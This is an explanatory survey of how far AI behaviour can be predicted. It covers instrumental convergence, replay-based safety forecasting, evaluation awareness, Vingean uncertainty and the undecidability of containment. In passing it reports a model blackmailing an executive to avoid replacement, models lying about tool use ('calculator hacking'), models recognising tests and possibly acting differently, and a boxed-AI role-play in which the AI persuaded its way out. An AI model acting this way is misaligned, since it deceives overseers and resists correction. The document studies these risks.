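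Training on human text resembles brain simulation, but it copies less. A simulated brain reproduces the mechanism behind a person's behaviour, so it should act like that person even in situations the person never wrote about. Training on text reproduces only what people wrote, and gradient descent may find a different mechanism that produces similar writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding numbers column by column but used a different method. We can also predict a simulated brain by asking what the person it copies would do. For a language model trained on the writing of millions of people, both honest and dishonest, that question has no definite answer until post-training has drawn out a particular character.

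Thorstad argues that training on human text still makes some mistakes much less likely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a machine with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this goal and asked whether it would consider doing that. It refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives efficiently and not to create unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that crude errors about goals are typical of simple programs and less likely in a system trained on text about nearly all human knowledge.

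The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but weaker evidence of how it would act. Nearly every human author would give the same answer to that question, and answering a question is different from carrying out a long task under pressure. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed an executive in a test could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

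A model trained on human writing inherits only part of its behaviour from that writing. The writing helps predict what the model will do in situations where it shows how a certain sort of character behaves, such as acting drastically when desperate. It is little help in predicting behaviour that comes from the model's internal mechanisms, such as a refusal that depends on punctuation.

### From reasons that suit almost any goal

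Bostrom's remaining method requires no knowledge of the machine's goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi will get further if it keeps running, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom's other examples of such means are preserving present goals, improving thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

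He expected this method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them. The orthogonality thesis also allows for machines with very strange goals, and this might be the only method left for predicting them.

Bostrom accepted that there are exceptions. An agent might miss out on a good deal if nobody trusts it to keep its promises, so it could have reason to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. An agent might also drop part of a goal if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth.

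### Does being useful make something likely?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from claiming that something would be useful to an agent to claiming that the agent will probably pursue it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require too much sacrifice and would probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and accumulate resources on the way, since that would delay the delivery.

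To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires. Each possible outcome gets a random value, with none favoured in advance, and Sia always takes the option with the highest expected value. In a single choice between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if only one of them would gain it resources.

Gallow found three biases when Sia has more than two options or faces a series of choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia sees ten different prizes on ten successive days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first one only a tenth of the time, so it will probably wait.

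A similar calculation explains why Sia tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If each is equally likely to be the one Sia values most, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

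These biases only partly match Bostrom's list. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent biased towards having more choices will tend to play. Gallow also stresses that an act can be improbable even when an agent is biased towards it. A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

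Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

### Replies to Gallow

One critic objected online that Gallow's models contain nothing like the actions on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision, not one particular model. Gallow thinks critics should instead examine how the argument assigns probabilities to desires, and has asked them to propose a better way. Assigning them this way raises the "random mind" problem again, so we learn as little about the machines people actually build from Gallow's figures as from Bostrom's thesis alone.

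In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and how likely it could make each one. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first option improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

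Survival is a good example. Suppose the world can end up in one of three states. If the agent shuts down, the result is the third state. If it survives, it can bring about any of the three, the third by doing nothing. An agent that prefers the first or second state therefore needs to survive. An agent that prefers the third doesn't mind either way, so suppose it tosses a coin. If each state is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it survives in five cases out of six.

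Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation. It treats the agent shutting down and the agent surviving but doing nothing as the same outcome, whereas Gallow allows Sia to care about the difference. Even if we treat them as different, three of the four outcomes require survival, so Sia would survive three times out of four. Gallow's Russian roulette gives a different answer because the safe option ends the game, whereas a real survivor would usually face other choices. Survival therefore looks like a better candidate for a convergent means than Gallow's discussion suggests, at least for agents with goals that extend into the future.

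Tarsney's result is less useful for predicting ordinary decisions, because in most real choices neither option includes everything the other offers. An agent that spends its money on information gains some possibilities and loses others, and nobody can say whether that gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

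Thorstad's main objection is that predicting a catastrophe requires showing that machines would pursue power so far that they permanently disempowered humanity, not just that they would find power useful or sometimes pursue it. For comparison, most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

Thorstad also criticises a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world, the best plan keeps options open. A machine that has shut down has only one possible future, so most of these rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can roam but never leave. By the same theorem, most rewards would favour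 entering Dreamland, so designers could retire an unwanted machine by giving it access to Dreamland. A defender might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but this would imply that simply counting states is a bad way to predict what the agent wants, which weakens the conclusion about shutdown too.

Instrumental convergence gives developers a reason to check whether a system resists being switched off or retrained, but they can't use it to estimate how likely resistance is. Cases of resistance are also hard to interpret. When a model resorts to blackmail because the company is about to replace it, its behaviour fits both Bostrom's thesis and the way frightened characters act in human stories.

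### Treating a system as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to extrapolate from a system's behaviour without knowing how it works, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as if it had beliefs and goals, works out which ones would explain its behaviour so far, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. For instance, someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

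*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps an observer guess what the bear will do as the climate warms, whatever is going on in its head. For the same reason, the intentional stance might work even for an alien mind that doesn't pursue its goals as a person would, as long as it pursues them fairly consistently.

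People tend to infer a system's beliefs and abilities from their experience of other people. A person who can solve a hard algebra problem can nearly always add two fractions, so anyone who sees them solve the first will expect them to manage the second. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing whether a question was answered correctly and then judging where else to expect success.

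People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. People avoid relying on a weak model after seeing it fail an easy question, but a strong model's correct answers can lead them to trust it on questions it gets wrong. Models have improved greatly since that study, but that doesn't necessarily make their abilities easier to predict.

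### Two agents that agree until something changes

Even an observer who avoids this mistake may have too little information. Bellot and colleagues asked how much anyone could infer from behaviour under very favourable conditions:

- The observer sees every decision the agent makes in a familiar setting, the circumstances, and how well things turn out.
- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
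- The agent always chooses what it expects to work best.
- The agent is competent, in the sense that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the familiar setting.

The agent may still have any of several world models, meaning sets of beliefs about what causes what. These can lead to all the same predictions in the familiar setting but different predictions in a new one.

The example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient belongs to. Two of the types have healthy blood pressure. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows what two possible agents expect.

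| Type of patient | Healthy blood pressure without the drug | Cured by, without the drug | Agent 1 expects with the drug | Agent 2 expects with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |
| Patients cured | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

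Without the drug, both agents correctly expect the same results, and both prefer B. With the drug, Agent 1 still chooses B but Agent 2 switches to A. The observer could not have learned which agent was which by watching them treat any number of ordinary patients.

The agents disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, which never have healthy blood pressure without the drug. The observer can use this to work out a range for B's overall lead in the agent's opinion. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 percent of patients. B cures all of them and A cures half, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points. For the other 60 percent, the agent might expect B to cure everyone and A no one, or the reverse, so the overall lead could be anywhere from $20 - 60 = -40$ to $20 + 60 = 80$ points. Since the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

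The result would be different if the new situation had been common before. Suppose 90 percent of ordinary patients had healthy blood pressure and responded to the treatments in the same way. B would lead by 45 points among them, and the remaining 10 percent could change this by at most 10 points. Any competent agent would then choose B, and the observer could be sure of this without looking inside the agent.

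Weaker assumptions make the range wider. If the agent's predictions can be slightly wrong, by 0.1 on a standard measure, the range in the original example grows to between −55 and 88 points. If the agent knows that something has changed but nobody knows how, the observer can't infer anything about its choice from past behaviour. The same is true if the observer has no idea how the agent's real goal relates to the one it seems to have. The range narrows if the observer has seen the agent in several settings or knows something about the causes involved.

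These results apply to any agent that acts as if it had a world model, however its mind works. They also support interpretability, because reading the agent's world model could distinguish Agent 1 from Agent 2 before the hospital introduced the drug.

### Replaying real conversations

New conditions are often not very new. Most people who talk to the latest chatbot ask much the same things as they asked the previous one, and OpenAI has used this to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

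1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the old model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model count how often each known kind occurs, and use these rates as the forecast.
5. After the release, measure the same things in real conversations and compare.

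The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The largest for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

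When the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. On the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, the replay method was right 92 percent of the time and the usual test 54 percent.

The replay did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate overall. The baseline was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 categories with large changes, the replay did better in eight. Developers most need a forecast when behaviour changes, which the baseline can never predict.

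Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. In a comparison between the replay and a simulation based on GPT-5.4's own conversations, where only the users' messages differed, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. This suggests better engineering could remove many of the largest errors.

Agents are harder to replay because their commands act on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitator had no special help, a model trying to pick out the real session was fooled only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitator could see the original session, the code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected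 from guessing.

Outside auditors without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones instead. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. OpenAI found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too imprecise to estimate the rate closely, but precise enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one.

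Replay's main weakness is that it can't reliably find very rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10 percent chance of containing one, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Old conversations can't include requests that nobody made because no earlier model could carry them out.

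### Systematic and erratic failures

How well people can predict a failure also depends on whether it is systematic. Suppose an assistant should order 10 chairs. One model always orders 12. Another orders 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Their average squared error is the same, $2^2 = 4$. In statistics, this error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

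Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The first model's error is all bias, so anyone who has seen a few of its orders can predict the next one exactly. The second model's error is all variance, so its average order is correct, but an observer can predict only how often it will go wrong in each direction.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues studied how capable models fail. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and measured incoherence as the share of their error that came from variance. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

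This counts somewhat against the fear that a capable machine will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Bostrom's thesis about useful means applies to agents that pursue goals fairly steadily, not to one that does something different on each attempt. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that is erratic, so a model can make far fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still be more incoherent. The result also doesn't rule out a rare, systematic failure that the chosen tasks didn't bring out.

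Erratic failures are not always safer than consistent ones. If copies of a model make independent mistakes, they are unlikely all to make the same one at once, so a second copy can often catch the first one's error. But nobody can find the fault by running the task once, and a single erratic command can still delete a database. Replay handles erratic failures quite well if they are common, because we can forecast their rate without knowing which conversation will go wrong.

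### When a system can recognise a test

All extrapolation from tests assumes that a system behaves in the test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell the two apart, weakens this assumption. A system with this ability may behave differently when it is being tested, and the tester has observed it only in tests.

A few realistic tests can be stronger evidence that a model is sound than a hundred obvious ones. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model is sound or that it misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test. If an unsound model recognised every test, it would pass them all, so passing would be no evidence of soundness. If it recognised 99 percent of tests, it would have a $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, chance of passing 100 in a row, and 100 passes would lower the probability that the model is unsound only from 50 to 27 percent. If it recognised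 just 5 percent of tests, a single pass would lower that probability from 50 to about 5 percent.

Commonly used tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The ordinary tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

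A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. Explicit remarks about being evaluated were less common in the written reasoning of models taking alignment tests, at 1.2 to 26.8 percent, compared with only 0.018 percent in real use. Measurements of activations suggest that models are also sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. A model that recognises a test may behave better or no differently, or it may behave worse if it treats the situation as a game in which nobody can get hurt. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

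Replay avoids most of these clues, but it covers only situations that ordinary users have already produced. Testers usually have to invent situations in which a model could sabotage its developers or copy its own weights, and these are the situations that models most easily recognise as tests. Developers' forecasts are therefore less trustworthy for rare disasters than for everyday misbehaviour.

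## Limits on predicting a more capable mind

People build machines that outperform them at a task because they can't work out the best actions themselves. Anyone who could predict every action of such a machine would have little need for it. People who can't predict its actions may still be able to predict other things about it, and the standard example is a game of chess against a much stronger player.

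### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Chess players earn ratings from their past results. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.909, and a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 0.990. As the gap widens, the weaker player becomes more certain of losing but no better at predicting the opponent's next move, which is called Vingean uncertainty.

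In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

You can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose a game has 40 critical moments, and at each one you see two moves that look equally good, but one keeps a winning position and the other loses it. You give each move a probability of 50 percent, whoever is playing. A player who tosses a coin will get all 40 right about once in a trillion games, while a player who can always see the difference will win every time. Your forecasts of the individual moves are the same for both players, so you expect the second player to win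 only because you know that they choose moves for their effect on the result.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that this has much to do with intelligence. One pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat, but not when the heating will switch on. Another noted that a pinball reaches the hole at the bottom by a path nobody can calculate. They are right that this isn't mysterious. But someone who knew the weather and the number of people in the room could work out when the heating would switch on, whereas a chess player who sees the whole board still can't work out Kasparov's move. And someone with the right odds for every bounce could calculate that the pinball will reach the bottom, but such a calculation is impossible in the game with 40 critical moments.

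### What the goal contributes

An observer can predict the result only by knowing what the player wants. If Kasparov is letting a child win, his skill makes his defeat more certain. Suppose an observer gives a probability $p$ that a strong player wants to win, and otherwise expects the player to try just as skilfully to lose. If $s$ is the expected score of that player when trying to win, the observer's forecast is

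$$ps + (1-p)(1-s)$$

With $p = 0.9$, the forecast is 0.827 for a lead of 400 points and 0.892 for a lead of 800, and it can't exceed 0.9 however large the lead. With $p = 0.5$, it is 0.5 whatever the players' ratings. Greater capability therefore makes a machine's results more predictable only to the extent that people know its goal. Developers of language models have evidence about their models' goals but can't look them up.

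Chess is also unusual because the players care only about the result. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn but is confident they will arrive. He would presumably also mind if the friend hit a cyclist on the way, and his confidence about arriving doesn't cover that. Yampolskiy thinks the great majority of paths to any desirable result are unsafe. This is another counting argument, and drivers don't pick routes at random. But Yampolskiy is right that knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its side effects. To predict those, an observer also has to know what else the agent cares about.

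Even when people don't know an agent's goal, they can rule some things out. In Yampolskiy's survey of the debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws of physics to do this. For example, even a very intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Bostrom expected competing superintelligent agents to follow some of the rules of economics, and a single one to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

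An observer might also recognise good design without knowing its purpose. If they found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, but not what the electricity was for. This guess, like Bostrom's forecast about space, relies on instrumental convergence, so objections to that thesis also apply to the guess. Such predictions are also very general. Knowing that an agent can't travel faster than light, for example, doesn't help a company predict whether the agent will delete its database.

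### Strategies that nobody thought of

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you could predict where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess at least as well as it does by making the same moves.

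A reader objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but at 100 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine 18 billion positions in three minutes. A person who managed one position a second, without sleeping, would need about 570 years to predict the resulting move. The limit on prediction therefore holds for people who have limited time and no machine to help them.

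The limits on prediction matter most to anyone who has to approve a machine before it runs, including a machine that designs its own successor. The approver can't know exactly what the new machine will see or do, and so can rely only on general statements about it. For example, Deep Blue's programmers could not show that it would move a certain rook on move 23, but they could show that it would make a legal move in every position.

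A system is cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the kinds of strategy it might use. This is usually because it is more intelligent than they are, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes how a system that is less competent overall may also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people have difficulty searching. Most anecdotes about programs that surprised their designers fit this second case. For instance, a program rewarded for its score in a game may find a way to collect more points by never finishing than by playing as its designers intended.

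A less competent system that searches in unexpected places can be harder to predict than Deep Blue. People can't predict Deep Blue's exact moves, but they can count on it to play well. With the less competent system, they can't predict the actions or count on the result. So people can't assume they will foresee what a machine will do just because it is less capable than they are. This problem is easier to fix, however, because people who see an unexpected action usually understand it at once and can look for others like it.

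Arbital calls a system strongly uncontainable if people wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even when they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over the walls. They wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. Whether people today are in the same position depends on the subject. Chemistry has well-tested rules, so a machine is unlikely to discover that lead turns into gold in a test tube. People know much less about human psychology, and past discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising.

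In a simple enough domain, people can foresee every option. Even a superintelligence can do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against someone who knows the basic strategy. But the game takes place in the real world, where a player may have options besides its moves on the board. In an Arbital example, the player turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A proof that an agent can't win through its moves therefore rules out winning only if the agent can affect nothing but the board.

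### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned Vinge's idea into a proof that a superintelligence must be unpredictable. It has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

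Step 3 doesn't account for time or tools. Someone who needs 570 years to find Deep Blue's next move can choose the same move but isn't as good at chess. A person who doesn't even know how the pieces move can find it in three minutes by running a second copy of the program. A person might also read the machine's plan, if it writes one down. The proof works only if the predictor has no more time than the machine and no outside help.

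Even then, the proof shows only that the person will fail to predict some decisions. A club player can predict that Kasparov will recapture a queen, and might predict most of his moves in a simple endgame, but can still lose by missing the few moves that matter. Yampolskiy acknowledges that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated worlds that nobody can predict exactly without running them. They found that a description that ignored small details could still be predictable.

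The proof doesn't cover general properties either. Knowing that Deep Blue will always make a legal move doesn't make someone good at chess, so step 2 fails for that kind of prediction. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which would follow if guaranteeing safety required predicting every action. But a guarantee that a program will never move a rook diagonally doesn't require predicting any of its moves. Other obstacles may still make perfect safety impossible.

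Yampolskiy also suggests estimating how surprising a machine will be from the difference in intelligence between it and the person predicting it. But a program that searches in unexpected places can surprise people far more intelligent than it is.

### What no program can decide

A second group of arguments, from the theory of computation, applies even to predictors with computers and unlimited time. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

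Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "stops", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can always be right. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to a checker for alignment, using a program that runs the checker on itself and misbehaves if the checker approves it.

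Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the halting problem to harm:

1. Suppose a checker can always determine whether running a program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if $T$ stops, and otherwise never gets that far.
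4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world. They define containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. They conclude that no program can do this in every case.

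The second half of the definition is important because a guard who stops every program never lets a harmful one through. A guard who lets a program run only after seeing a valid proof that it is harmless also never lets a harmful one through, but will sometimes stop a harmless program because nobody has found a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, a checker will have a small but positive error rate. Under their theorem, all of those errors could be false alarms, which would make a machine less useful but not less safe.

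Rice's theorem, from 1953, is a more general result. No method can decide, for all programs, whether a program's input-output behavior has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is built. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting.

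Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that containment may not be a property of inputs and outputs. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give the same answer as a program that never touched the secret. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret from the first program only. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

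This is correct about Rice's theorem, but the four-step argument works without it. If the harmful act in step 2 is writing the secret into memory, a checker for that act would also solve the halting problem. Fox suspects that containment is undecidable for other reasons, including five role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked his way out three times. Those experiments are evidence that guards can be persuaded, which is a separate question from whether containment is decidable.

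### Proofs about one program

The best-known reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It points out that the theorem concerns a single method that must work for all programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but there are many proofs of Pythagoras' theorem.

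Rice's theorem also implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it adds two numbers correctly. For example, someone could write a program that adds correctly unless another program eventually stops. This doesn't put pocket calculators beyond human control, because their designers had no reason to make addition depend on whether another program stops.

The illustration Alfonseca and colleagues use supports CSER's position more than their own. They describe busy beavers, tiny programs that do as much work as possible before they stop. No method can identify the busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best known program with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 other five-state programs run forever. In 2024 an online group of researchers and amateurs settled the last five-state cases and proved that the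 record can't be beaten. People solved every case of that size even though the general problem is undecidable, but it took decades, and these programs are far smaller than any useful AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the reply. They accept that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine meant to end poverty or epidemics can't be restricted in this way. CSER answers that a machine could surpass people at everything they routinely do without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people mostly follow procedures that serve some purpose.

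Today's AI agents routinely write and run new programs, which brings practice closer to Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption. Developers can still avoid the halting problem by setting a time limit, because anyone can then run the program until the limit and see whether it has stopped. Checking every possible input is much harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses a standard result about whether any input makes a program accept within $T$ steps. That question is decidable, but a limit that takes only 20 digits to write down may allow $10^{19}$ steps or more, so the work can grow exponentially with the length of the question.

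### How far this helps with trained networks

CSER's reply works best for programs that somebody writes with a proof in mind. Nobody writes the weights of a language model, and gradient descent doesn't favour weights that are easy to reason about. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even if they are predictable in principle.

A network is hard to check because it has too many possible inputs, not because of the halting problem. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce one token, so it always finishes. Melo and colleagues note that if the input has $L$ bits, someone could in principle check all $2^L$ inputs. But an input of 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of text, has about $10^{30}$ possible values, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

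A better method is to divide the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a simple linear formula, and to check one region at a time. If each neuron turns negative sums into zero, a region is a set of inputs that switch on the same neurons. A network of 300 neurons could have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off neurons, although many never occur.

Mathematicians have proved that some questions about a neural network's behavior take at least exponential time to answer in the worst case, whatever method is used. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, that calculate with numbers of fixed length. It shows that determining whether any input makes such a network give a certain answer is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, which means that the time needed for the hardest cases grows at least exponentially. *Transformers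 are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves a similar hardness result for determining whether two transformers of a simplified kind always give the same answers.

These results concern the hardest networks that anyone could construct. Trained networks may be easier to check, but nobody has shown that any leading language model is. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* bases its result on transformers that can count up to enormous numbers, and suggests looking for types that can't count as high and might be easier to check.

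Some properties of a network are easy to prove whatever its weights are. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that should output a probability. If its last step converts every number to one between 0 and 1, the output will be in that range whatever the network has learned. They propose building AI systems from parts and operations with such proofs, so that the whole systems have the property too. The difficulty is finding a formula for the property people want. Nobody has one for "harmless", for example, and a proof about the wrong formula would be of little use.

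Running a network in a loop, as an agent does, brings back the problem of undecidability. *Iterated Narrow Networks* reports that networks only four neurons wide can carry out any computation if they run in a loop. Checking each output separately is also not enough, since a hundred harmless-looking commands may do harm together. Melo and colleagues recommend forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes its behaviour decidable again, though not necessarily practical to check.

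Gumbau Mezquita replies that a time limit doesn't help with a machine that rewrites itself. For a broad class of rewriting rules, no method can decide for every system whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. But CSER's reply applies here too, because the theorem is again about all systems. A program that switches every day between two harmless messages never stops changing, yet anyone can prove that it will always print one of the two. A machine could likewise accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety, but it would have to reject any improvement it couldn't prove safe, and for a large trained network that might be nearly all of them.

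### Chaos

Some things are unpredictable for a superintelligence too. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that in a chaotic system any error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. If the error is $e_0$ at the start and grows at a rate $\lambda$, it reaches a size $E$ that makes the forecast useless after a time

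$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E}{e_0}$$

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for about ten more days, and measuring a million times more accurately for about 20. Weather forecasts are the classic example. After about ten days, they become worse than a guess based on the local climate. More intelligence helps very little here, and quantum physics makes some uncertainty at the scale of atoms unavoidable, which limits how precise measurements can be.

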